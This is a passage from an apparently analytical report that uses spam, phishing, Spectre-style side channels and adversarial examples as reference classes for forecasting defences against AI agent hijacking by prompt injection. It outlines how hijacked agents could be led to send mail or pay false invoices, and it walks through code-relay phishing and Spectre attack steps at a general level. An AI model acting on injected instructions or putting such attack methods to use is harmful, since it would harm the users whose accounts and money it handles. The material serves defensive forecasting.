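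Defenders could also target spammers' income. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam for *Click Trajectories* (2011) and placed over 100 orders to trace the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a web domain for under a dollar, but setting up a new merchant account took days or weeks. Virus Bulletin, in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), doubted that closing the banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

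Both turned out to be partly right. After Visa tightened its rules in 2011, brand owners made test purchases and reported the accounts that took payment. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that nearly all the reported accounts disappeared within 30 days. Sellers of counterfeit software, who faced a complaint about every new account, largely gave up. Pharmacies mostly moved to other banks. Some began demanding identity documents to screen out test buyers, which also drove away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. This hurt because margins were thin. Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, gave profit as 16.3% in a breakdown of the business, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would have eliminated it.

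### Proving who sent a message

Gates also wanted proof of the sender's identity. Engineers developed three standards for this over the following decade:

- SPF verifies that the server sending a message is one that the sender's domain has authorised.
- DKIM uses a digital signature to verify that a domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
- DMARC verifies that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

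None of them verifies that anyone wants the message. A spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it perfectly.

The standards spread slowly while they were voluntary. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects surveys of the million most popular websites, which found SPF on about 37% of domains in an early count and 54% in a later one. Then the large providers made authentication a condition of delivery. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that from February 2024 anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail would have to authenticate them, let recipients unsubscribe with one click and stay below a set rate of spam complaints. Yahoo introduced similar rules.

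Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's own measurements. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, and the figures cover only Gmail. They also measure compliance, which is easier to change than the amount of spam. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) does report that users saw 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier, but Google credits new AI filters it introduced in the meantime.

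Artem Berezin, writing in 2026 for RIPE Labs, found that only 46.9% of 458,467 domains with a DMARC record enforced it. Most of the other domains' owners did the minimum, publishing a record but asking receivers to do nothing about forged mail.

### How much is sent, and how much arrives

Spam's share of email went higher than Brightmail's 60%. Cluley, in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, cites a Microsoft report from about 2009 that put spam at 97% of all email. The newest full-year figure, from the security company Kaspersky (2026), is 44.99% for 2025. Kaspersky calculates it from its own telemetry and counts scams, phishing and malware as spam. The three companies had different customers and probably different definitions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

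Far less spam reaches people. Kumaran says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, at most about 15 million a day get through, or one every five or six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Google reported in 2024. Many Gmail users would doubt that figure, and the true number is probably higher because Google can count only the spam that it or its users recognise.

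Even if the filtering rate is taken at face value, a filter this good would miss the threshold in the laboratory question about hijacking. If each message had a 0.1% chance of getting through, at least one of 500 would get through 39% of the time, far above the limit of one scenario in 40 (2.5%).

### Would an imperfect filter be good enough for agents?

Email users can tolerate the spam that gets through because an unwanted advertisement takes only a second to delete, so the filter can let doubtful messages through. With an agent that has access to someone's email account, a single error can lead it to send a resignation letter. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack, which would also block a lot of ordinary work. A single error does little harm when an agent only summarises public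 web pages, but it can do serious harm with most useful agents.

Large providers also see most of the traffic. Spam goes out in bulk, so they can use reports from the first recipients to protect the rest. Of the machines in the Storm botnet that a major blacklist added only after they had started sending spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. AI agents compare fairly well with email on this point, since a few companies run the most popular models and could spot an attack repeated across many customers. But a hijacker can target a single firm, and users can't report an attack that is hidden from them.

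Users can usually undo an email filter's mistakes, because a real message wrongly marked as spam is still in the junk folder. Whether they can undo an agent's mistake depends on the action. A user can discard a bad draft or reverse a change to a file with a saved history, but can't recall leaked data. Developers can limit irreversible mistakes, for example by delaying outgoing messages or asking the user to approve payments.

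The economics are also less favourable to defenders. If an attempt at hijacking costs one cent and a success brings in $100, the attacker profits when more than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers succeeded against the most resistant model at 50 times that rate. They were skilled and knew their targets, so the comparison is rough, but a company's files or a bank transfer can be worth far more than a spammer's commission on pills.

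### Dating the four levels

These dates are for bulk advertising. Deceptive messages that steal logins have a different record.

| Level | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | About 2008; not reached if one message is enough to do harm | Webmail filters coped well with Storm's constantly varied messages |
| 2. Default in new products | About 2008 | The same services filtered mail for every new account |
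| 3. Installed base covered | Between 2008 and 2023 for most mailboxes; not reached for sender authentication | Many small mail servers had no effective filter in 2008; Gmail alone now covers billions of users |
| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | During the 2010s | A judgement; Prince (2009), in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, still called spam a nuisance to companies and consumers |

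Level 4 has an exception. Berezin says that anyone who sets up an independent mail server in 2026 will struggle to get its messages accepted, so spam still affects how people run mail servers, even if it doesn't affect how they use email.

Level 1 took about 14 years, counting from 1994. All of the work was incremental, since a spammer who finds wording that the filter passes still reaches the inbox. Level 2 came at the same time because a webmail provider runs the filter on its own servers, so an improvement reaches new and old accounts together. Sender authentication depends on the owner of each domain and is still incomplete after two decades.

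## Phishing: what training, filters and new login methods achieved

Phishing deceives people who have legitimate access to something valuable, such as a bank account, a mailbox or a company's payment system. In the classic version, an email that seems to come from a bank links to a copy of the bank's login page. The victim types in a password, and the criminal uses it on the real site. Criminals were already stealing AOL passwords with similar tricks in the mid-1990s.

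### How far a phished employee resembles a hijacked agent

In both phishing and prompt injection, an attacker without access exploits a person or AI agent that has it. The attacker's message arrives through an ordinary channel, and the resulting request reaches the bank or mail server from an authorised user. The targets can't avoid reading messages from strangers, because an accounts clerk has to open invoices and an email agent has to open email.

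The agent has some advantages over a person. Its developer can test it against thousands of attacks and give every customer the improved version, which no employer can do with staff. But copies of a model share their weaknesses, so wording that works against one copy will probably work against many.

A more important difference is that classic phishing steals a password for use on the attacker's own computer, while a hijacked agent does the harm itself, inside the user's account, without revealing a password. It is more like an employee who receives a false invoice and pays it. The architectural change that engineers found for phishing protects logins, so it works much better against password theft than against this kind of fraud.

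### Blocklists and filters

In October 2006, new versions of Firefox and Internet Explorer began checking the pages people visited against lists of known phishing sites. These blocklists can't protect anyone from a site until somebody has found it. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry association that collects reports of phishing, counts 1,069,681 phishing sites in three months, or nearly 12,000 a day. Blocklists may increase this number, since a criminal whose site is blocked can open another.

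Email filters have the same limits against phishing as against spam, but each missed email can do more damage. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) gives the example of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees. It receives some 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. Even at a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through each month, or roughly two for every three employees. This figure is an illustration, not a measured count, but it explains why employers also train their staff.

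### What training achieved in San Diego

The same hospital system tested its training in an unusually large experiment, analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). For eight months of 2023, 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month, and those who clicked on the link failed.

The hospital had randomly divided the employees into five groups of just under 4,000. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. Some emails were much more convincing than others, so the researchers sent each one to employees in all five groups.

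On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more between emails, from under 2% of recipients for a fake notice about their Outlook password to 31% for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

An attacker usually needs only one employee to click. Suppose a criminal writes to 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If training cuts each employee's chance to 8.3%, the criminal still gets a click 82% of the time.

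The training probably had a small effect partly because few people did it. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions and ended more than half within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had just taken the hospital's compulsory annual course failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

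The study counts clicks, not stolen passwords, and covers one employer. But Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which also found no benefit from this kind of training.

A better argument for training is that it gets people to report phishing, which the San Diego study did not measure. The security company DomainTools quotes a 2025 finding by Verizon that about 21% of recently trained users reported phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. Like the San Diego study, Verizon found that training had only a small effect on clicks. As with spam, reports help most against emails sent in bulk.

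The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* still recommends training and notes that 62% of breaches involve a human element. That figure is a good reason to want effective training, but it is not evidence that current training works.

### Why a typed code fails and a passkey holds

Many sites ask for a one-time code as well as a password, so that a stolen password is useless alone. Criminals get round this by relaying the code:

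1. The victim types a password into the fake page, and the criminal's server enters it on the real site.
2. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too.
3. The victim types the code, and the server passes it on before it expires.

When a phishing site relays a victim's password and login code to the real site, the real site logs the criminal in, because the code contains no information about where the victim typed it. Criminals rent out this kind of relay as a service. Microsoft reported in 2026 that one such service, Tycoon2FA, had partly recovered from a disruption by changing its hosting and domain registration.

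A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey does the same job with a key stored on the phone or computer itself, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Logging in works like this:

1. When the user registers, the device creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key for the site. It stores the private key together with the site's address.
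2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser tells the device the address of the page the user is really on, and the device looks for a key with that address.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the random number, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site fails at the third step because the device has no key for its address, even if that address differs from the real one by a single letter that the user overlooks. Forwarding the real site's random number doesn't help the criminal, because the browser still passes on the fake address. The user also has no secret to type, so the criminal can't talk the user into revealing one.

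This meets the test for an architectural change because the fake page would not obtain a usable login even if a criminal found wording that persuaded every reader. Ho and colleagues also recommend password managers that make the same check and fill in a password only on the correct site, but a determined victim can still copy the password by hand.

Google began requiring its staff to use physical security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 the company told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had found no phishing takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since the requirement began. This is Google's own statement and covers only takeovers it knew of. Still, Google is an attractive target, and the contrast with San Diego is large. Google's employees probably kept clicking on bad links, but those clicks no longer led to stolen logins.

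### Common at large services, used for a minority of logins

According to Biometric Update, an October 2025 index of large services, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, found that 93% of their accounts could use a passkey. Only 36% of those accounts had one, and passkeys accounted for 26% of sign-ins.

*Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, among users of the password manager Dashlane, passkeys made up 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay between July 2025 and June 2026. People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the passkey share among all users could well be lower.

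The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) is more optimistic. The alliance, which develops the passkey standard, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use, and 75% of the consumers it surveyed had enabled one on at least one account. But someone with one passkey may still have dozens of passwords. In its survey of 1,400 larger organisations, 57% said their employees mostly signed in by a method open to phishing, and 30% said their employees mostly used passkeys.

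A passkey also gives limited protection while the site still accepts a password. A phisher can use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead. Few services have prevented this by making passkeys compulsory, though Muncaster reports that LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users.

### What a passkey leaves open

When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Malware on the user's computer can copy the cookie, and on many sites the criminal can then use the account without logging in. SpyCloud, which sells protection against such theft, cites Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infection with data-stealing malware in the previous year. The leaks' contribution is hard to judge without knowing how many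 other companies had similar leaks but escaped ransomware.

Criminals can also get into accounts through the recovery process, by pretending to be a customer or employee who has lost a phone. Every service needs such a process because people lose their phones. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access after a user lost a passkey. Of those, 40% cited verification with help from a manager or colleague, who may also be deceived.

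Some attacks get the victim to approve the criminal's access on the real site. Televisions and other devices without a keyboard often display a short code, which the user enters on a phone or computer to log the device in. In device code phishing, the criminal starts such a login and sends the code to the victim with a plausible excuse. The victim enters it on the real site, perhaps using a passkey, which logs in the criminal's device. Malicious apps gain access in a similar way, by getting users to grant them permission to read their email. Microsoft saw early signs of device code phishing in the first quarter of 2026, though not yet on the scale of older methods.

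Criminals can obtain fraudulent payments without access to anyone's account. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money. APWG describes a gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching, along with a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the target company's executives. The employee who pays is properly logged in to the company's real payment system.

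### Did the harm fall or move?

No source measures all the harm from phishing, and the main ones count different things.

APWG counts phishing sites that its members and the public report. APWG (2026) recorded 3.8 million in 2025, up slightly from 3.76 million in 2024, and June 2026 had the highest monthly total since April 2023. These figures count attempts and don't measure how many people lost anything, but they suggest that criminals still find fake sites worth building.

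Victims of online crime reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Phishing and spoofing made up nearly a fifth of complaints but weren't in the top ten crimes by loss published by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, so their recorded losses were below $282 million, the figure for tenth place. The recorded losses probably understate the role of phishing, because if a stolen password leads to a fraudulent payment, the loss may be recorded under a different crime.

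Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, business email compromise $3 billion and fake technical support $2.1 billion. These three crimes, romance scams and impersonation of government officials account for about 74% of all reported losses. In most of these crimes the victims send the money themselves, so a passkey would not have helped. It would have prevented some business email compromise, though, because criminals sometimes take over a real mailbox first.

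Verizon studies how breaches at organisations begin. In its 2026 data, according to Security Point Break (2026), the share that began with stolen or misused credentials fell to 13%, while the share that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. The fall in the credential share may overstate progress against phishing, because part of it is due to a change in how Verizon classifies cases, and a share can fall without the number of cases falling. Credential abuse still played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

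Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* reports a nearly opposite result from Cisco Talos, whose specialists help companies after an attack. Phishing was the first step in just over half of their cases between March and June 2026, up from a third the quarter before. Such a large jump in three months suggests that Talos has few cases or that the mix changes from quarter to quarter, so Verizon's much larger sample deserves more weight.

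There are clearer signs that criminals are changing how they reach people. APWG reports that phishing by text message rose 40% in one quarter and phishing by voice call rose 20%. In simulations described by Verizon (2026), lures sent by phone or text had a median success rate 40% higher than those sent by email. This shift mostly gets round email filters, but a passkey still protects someone who reaches a fake login page from a text message.

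Total harm has therefore grown as passkeys have spread, but passkeys probably displaced little of it. Most logins still don't use them, and investment fraud never depended on fake login pages. The growth does show that protecting logins can do little about total losses when most of the money is lost to other kinds of deception.

A forecast made in 2017 that phishing would be solved by 2026 could be judged right or wrong. Fake login pages stopped working against companies that required security keys, but losses from deceptive messages kept rising. Progress on agent hijacking could be similarly mixed. A new design might stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's email, and the agent could then pass the laboratory question. If asked to pay its user's bills, the same agent might still pay a false invoice, because the invoice contains false information rather than instructions.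 A forecast that hijacking will reach level 1 is therefore weak evidence about level 4.

### Dating the four levels

| Level | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | About 2017 for fake login pages; not reached for fraudulent payments | Google's results after requiring security keys |
| 2. Default in new products | Not reached by December 2026 | Even large services that offer passkeys mostly still accept passwords |
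| 3. Installed base covered | Not reached by December 2026 | Passkeys made up 26% of sign-ins at large services in late 2025 |
| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | Not reached by December 2026 | Employers still pay for filters and training, and reported losses from online fraud are rising |

Phishing defenses reached level 1 about two decades after the first AOL thefts, and only against one form of the attack. A forecaster building a reference class could reasonably count phishing as two problems: fake login pages, which an architectural change solved at level 1, and fraudulent payment requests, which remain unsolved. Counting it as one would mean choosing between those outcomes, and the choice would affect the base rate.

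## Side-channel attacks: leaks that return with new hardware

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, such as its running time or power use, that reveals something about the data involved. Like phishing, side channels are better counted as two problems. The first is protecting one secret key in one program, which engineers can now do fairly well. The second is stopping leaks between all the programs that share a processor. Engineers have not managed this, and new hardware keeps bringing those leaks back.

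### How timing gives away a password

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who learns only that a guess was wrong may have to try all 26^8 (about 209 billion) combinations of lower-case letters.

An attacker who can also time the answer starts with 26 guesses that differ only in the first letter. The program takes slightly longer to check the guess with the correct first letter, because it goes on to the second. The attacker keeps that letter and moves to the next position. This takes at most 26 guesses for each of the eight positions, or 208 in total. For a password of n characters from an alphabet of k, timing reduces the maximum number of guesses from k^n to k × n.

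In practice the timing differences are tiny and other activity on the machine obscures them, so the attacker repeats each guess and averages the times. Repeating each of the 208 guesses 10,000 times takes about two million attempts, or 35 minutes at 1,000 attempts a second. Trying every password at that rate would take more than six years. Openwall, an open-source security project, mentions a leak of this kind in TENEX, an early time-sharing system.

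The remedy is to compare all eight letters every time and answer only at the end. Programmers call this constant-time code, because its running time does not depend on the secret. Here it adds at most seven comparisons per guess.

### From cipher machines to shared processors

In 1956 British intelligence bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian Embassy in London, and codebreakers worked out the machine's settings each morning from the sound of its clicks. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces modern side-channel attacks to operations like this one.

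In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels. A side channel works in much the same way, except that the program leaks the data unintentionally.

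Lampson thought a system could close these channels, for example by slowing programs down or adding pointless disk accesses, but he warned that this might be very inefficient. A customer who could accept some leakage could instead limit how much data got through, with less loss of efficiency. In 1975 Steven Lipner was more pessimistic, concluding that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

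Attacks on cryptography came later. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a system took to decrypt messages could reveal its entire secret key, and by the end of the decade he and his colleagues had shown the same for power consumption. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's private key over a local network. Around 2005 Daniel Bernstein and Colin Percival each extracted keys through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, so one program can time its own memory accesses to learn which parts another has used.

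All these attacks observed calculations that the victim's program was supposed to perform, so developers could harden only the few programs that handled valuable secrets. Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, also exploited calculations that the program was not supposed to perform, and hardening those few programs was no longer enough.

### How Spectre works

A program's next step often depends on a value that is still being fetched from memory, and the fetch can take several hundred processor cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor predicts the next step and starts on it, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the prediction is right, and when it is wrong, the processor discards the results and has lost little compared with waiting.

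Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turning and walks back but leaves footprints in the mud. In a processor, the footprints are changes to the cache. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how an attacker can use them:

1. A program checks that each request stays within the data the requester may read. The attacker makes many permitted requests, and the processor's records then favour the prediction that the check will pass.
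2. The attacker makes a forbidden request. While the check is still waiting for a value, the processor runs ahead and reads the secret.
3. The next instruction loads a piece of memory whose location depends on the secret, which puts that piece in the cache.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the piece of memory stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times several memory accesses. The fast one shows which piece was in the cache, and therefore what the secret was.

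The program has no bug, and the processor is working as intended. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel, AMD and Arm designs, which together ran most of the world's computers and phones.

Meltdown, which became public at the same time, was easier to deal with. Some processors, mainly Intel's, checked too late whether a program had permission to read the operating system's memory. Operating-system patches blocked the attack, and Randal thinks later hardware can prevent this type of leak with reasonably low overhead. Designers could check permission earlier and keep speculative execution, but that doesn't stop Spectre, which exploits the prediction itself.

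### Why Google's engineers expected it to stay

The engineers responsible for Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs code from every website a user visits, spent much of 2018 attacking and defending their own product. Their paper, *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), was pessimistic in its conclusion.

The argument is close to an impossibility result. A processor has a visible state, which programs can read, and a hidden state, such as the contents of its cache and its record of past branches. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible one. Optimisations use the hidden state to make programs run faster, so two runs with the same visible state can take different times. Since the hidden state depends on earlier data, anyone who can time the runs can learn something about that data from the same difference in speed that makes the optimisation useful.

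Browser makers first tried to make clocks less precise. McIlroy and colleagues showed that an attacker could repeat and amplify a tiny timing difference until even a coarse clock could detect it. Memory-safe languages didn't help either, because on most processors of the time, a program that obeyed every rule of its language could still read all the memory in its own process.

The team also measured what several software defences cost on a standard JavaScript benchmark.

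| Defence | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| Pause speculation at every branch | 2.8 times |
| Replace vulnerable jumps with a safer sequence, called a retpoline | 1.52 times |
| Blank out addresses after a wrong prediction | 1.19 times |
| Force array positions into the permitted range | 1.10 times |

None of these defences covers every variant, and the team wrote that one variant "defeats everything we could think of". Even the defence with the lowest overhead is at the roughly 10% limit above which, according to Szekeres and colleagues, memory defences tended not to spread. Software defences were also fragile. One engineer accidentally removed some of the protections while improving the compiler, because the extra instructions appeared to do nothing.

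The argument shows that optimised hardware leaks information about its hidden state, but an attacker benefits only by sharing that hardware with a victim. Chrome's developers accepted the leak within a process and put different websites in separate processes.

### Eight years of patches

Randal counted hundreds of papers on Spectre-type attacks by 2023. Trujillo and Yan's chronology in *TONTOU* shows how defences fared against just one branch of these attacks, those that target the kernel (the core of the operating system).

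| Defence | Attack that later got past it |
|---|---|
| Retpolines (2018) | Retbleed (2022) |
| Hardware separation of predictions for user programs and the kernel, on Intel | Branch History Injection (2022) |
| A centralised, cleaned return instruction on AMD (2022) | Inception (2023) |
| Clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel, on Intel | Training Solo (2025) |
| A safer return sequence on AMD (2023) | Interrupt injection (2026) |

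The last attack is Trujillo and Yan's own, published in August 2026. Most current defences clear or isolate the processor's predictions before the kernel uses them, but there is always a short gap between the two steps. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel during this gap, and handling the interrupt contaminates the predictions again. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with all default defences on, the researchers read protected memory at 5.47 bytes per second. They located the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts.

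AMD released a patch, while Intel left its guidance unchanged in its security notice *TONTOU* (2026). Arm told the researchers that it does not actively protect against this type of leak. Blocking interrupts during the gap would close it, but MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that this would probably slow computers too much to be practical.

Other attacks have crossed different boundaries. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes a 2025 attack on the separation between cloud customers' virtual machines and the machine that hosts them. It affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors and older Intel processors. In September 2026, the research group VUSec announced Branch Target Reuse, which targets software that generates code while it runs (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The attack leaked the hash of a Linux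 root password in minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*). *SKYFALL* followed in November. It relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier attack, but the attacker must already control the host machine.

Spectre has also appeared on processors from newer suppliers. RISC-V is an open processor design that any company can build on. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major variants on fast RISC-V processors from two makers. A company that adopts speculative execution for its speed therefore also gets the leak, and the software defences developed over years for Intel, AMD and Arm do not carry over directly.

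This record may make the general problem look harder than it is. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many of the successful attacks to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions. Randal argues that the industry has kept using older defences even though researchers have proposed faster and more complete ones. Better engineering could probably have prevented some of the attacks in the table. But companies with a strong incentive to avoid another Spectre have had almost nine years to fix the problem, and none of the three main designs has a complete defence in general use.

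### Protecting one key

Cryptographers had more success because they had much less code to protect. In constant-time cryptographic code, the order of the instructions and the memory addresses they use do not depend on the key. This can slow an algorithm down, but encryption is usually a small part of a program's work.

Sometimes the safe version is also faster. Bernstein's 2005 attack worked on AES, a widely used cipher, because ordinary AES software looked up table values at positions that depended on the key. In 2010 Intel added AES instructions to its processors. These instructions need no tables, take the same time for every key and run faster than the software they replaced, so developers had good reason to adopt them even if they didn't care about side channels.

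Whether constant-time code protects a key still depends on the processor. In 2024 researchers recovered keys from constant-time code on Apple's M1 chip with an attack called GoFetch. It exploited the way the chip fetched data in advance to save time, sometimes treating ordinary values in memory as addresses to fetch from. With Spectre, an attacker may also be able to read the key through another part of the same program that nobody hardened. Researchers have responded with tools such as *Serberus* (2023), which adds protection when a developer compiles cryptographic code, and processor designs such as *ProSpeCT* (2023), which aims to keep constant-time code safe during speculation.

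These attacks show that the narrow problem is not fully solved. But a developer who wants to protect a key knows which code to examine and which rules to follow, and the rules are usually practical to follow.

### Separating strangers

Chrome's move to separate processes, called site isolation, doesn't require anyone to find every leak. If a bank's page and a malicious page are in different processes, the malicious page can read its own process's memory without finding the bank's data. Google said the feature used 10–13% more memory when it switched it on for most desktop users in 2018. Such measures reduce what a successful attacker can reach, but Bournemouth University's *Google shares Spectre PoC targeting browser JavaScript engines* points out that they do not stop anyone from attempting the attack. They also depend on the processor to keep processes apart, and several of the later attacks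 crossed that boundary.

Cloudflare runs small programs for thousands of customers within a single process, because separate processes would start more slowly and cost more. In 2021 its researchers demonstrated a Spectre attack on this system that leaked 120 bits an hour. Cloudflare then began to monitor programs for signs of an attack and to move suspicious ones into their own processes. According to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), attackers could avoid detection only by slowing down to about one bit an hour, which seemed to make the attack infeasible.

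Schwarzl and Pedersen later tested the live system again, using programs they controlled, and leaked 12 bits a second without triggering the defence. The time needed to steal a 256-bit key shows how much the estimate had changed:

| Attack | Leak rate | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Expected limit for an undetected attack | 1 bit an hour | 11 days |
| Demonstrated in 2021 | 120 bits an hour | 2 hours |
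| Demonstrated in the later test | 12 bits a second | 21 seconds |

Cloudflare had in effect chosen Lampson's easier option, limiting the leak instead of closing it. It based the limit on the best attack known at the time, so the limit held only until someone found a better one. Since September 2025, the company has also used a hardware feature that blocks one customer's code from reading another's memory, but Schwarzl and Pedersen say this doesn't fully solve Spectre either.

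A low attack success rate against an AI agent likewise reflects only today's attacks, and a new technique could raise it far more than a gradual trend would suggest.

### Many papers, few known attacks

Researchers have found leaks in many kinds of components. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of how researchers test side-channel attacks, lists papers on graphics chips, circuits that fetch data in advance, and processors' idle states. Yet there is hardly any public evidence that criminals use these attacks.

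A month after Spectre and Meltdown became public, Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked into reports of almost 140 related samples. Most seemed to be demonstrations of the flaws, and there was no sign of real malware. TechBeacon's *Spectre returns to haunt us* reports that in 2021 a researcher found the first public exploit that could do real damage, again without evidence of actual attacks. Intel wrote in August 2026 that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors, and Cloudflare found no signs of exploitation over three years.

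Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign that anything is wrong, and Intel and Cloudflare have a commercial interest in reassuring customers. But investigators regularly catch spyware that exploits memory errors, even though its makers work hard to hide it. If Spectre attacks were common, investigators would probably have caught some of them too.

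A better explanation for the low number of attacks is that attackers have easier options. Most of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, adapt it to a particular processor and wait while data comes out a few bytes at a time. Sending a phishing email takes much less effort. The defences also make these attacks harder, even if none is complete. So the low number is good evidence that losses have been small, but poor evidence that the defences would hold against a serious effort. Attacks could also become more common if engineers closed off the easier routes.

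An attacker can attempt hijacking with just an ordinary email, so hijacking doesn't have the same natural protection. A forecaster shouldn't assume that hijacking losses will stay low just because Spectre losses did.

### Dating the four levels

| Level | One key in one program | Any secret on shared hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | About 2010 | Not reached by December 2026 |
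| 2. Default in new products | During the 2010s | Not reached by December 2026 |
| 3. Installed base covered | Largely, by about 2020, for software that receives updates | Not reached by December 2026 |
| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | During the 2010s | Reached for most users; not for browser makers and cloud companies |

The 2010 date is based on Intel's AES instructions, and the later dates in that column are judgements about the main cryptographic libraries. The narrow problem took about 14 years to reach level 1, counting from Kocher's attack in 1996. The general problem has been open for 53 years counting from Lampson, or almost nine counting from Spectre. As for the last row, most people use computers as if side channels didn't exist, but only because browser makers and cloud companies accept slower or more expensive systems on their behalf.

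Hijacking could divide in the same way, into a narrow problem and a general one. Developers might secure one sensitive action, such as paying a new supplier, by preventing any outside text from affecting it. An agent that reads anything and can do almost anything for its user is closer to the shared processor, since much of its usefulness comes from freely combining information from many sources. The laboratory question covers many scenarios, so the general problem is a better guide to the answer, even though the dates for the narrow problem are more encouraging.

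## Adversarial examples: a problem in machine learning open since 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph and the model is a classifier, which assigns each image to a category. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person. The classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly.

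*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images. Thirteen years later, the problem is still open. It resembles agent hijacking more closely than the older problems do, because the weakness is in a trained model rather than in code that a programmer can correct. Progress on it is also unusually well documented, since researchers have tested hundreds of defences on the same few sets of images.

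### Why an invisible change is enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the largely linear way in which networks add up many small effects. For example, suppose a simplified classifier labels images from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier scales each number to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero.

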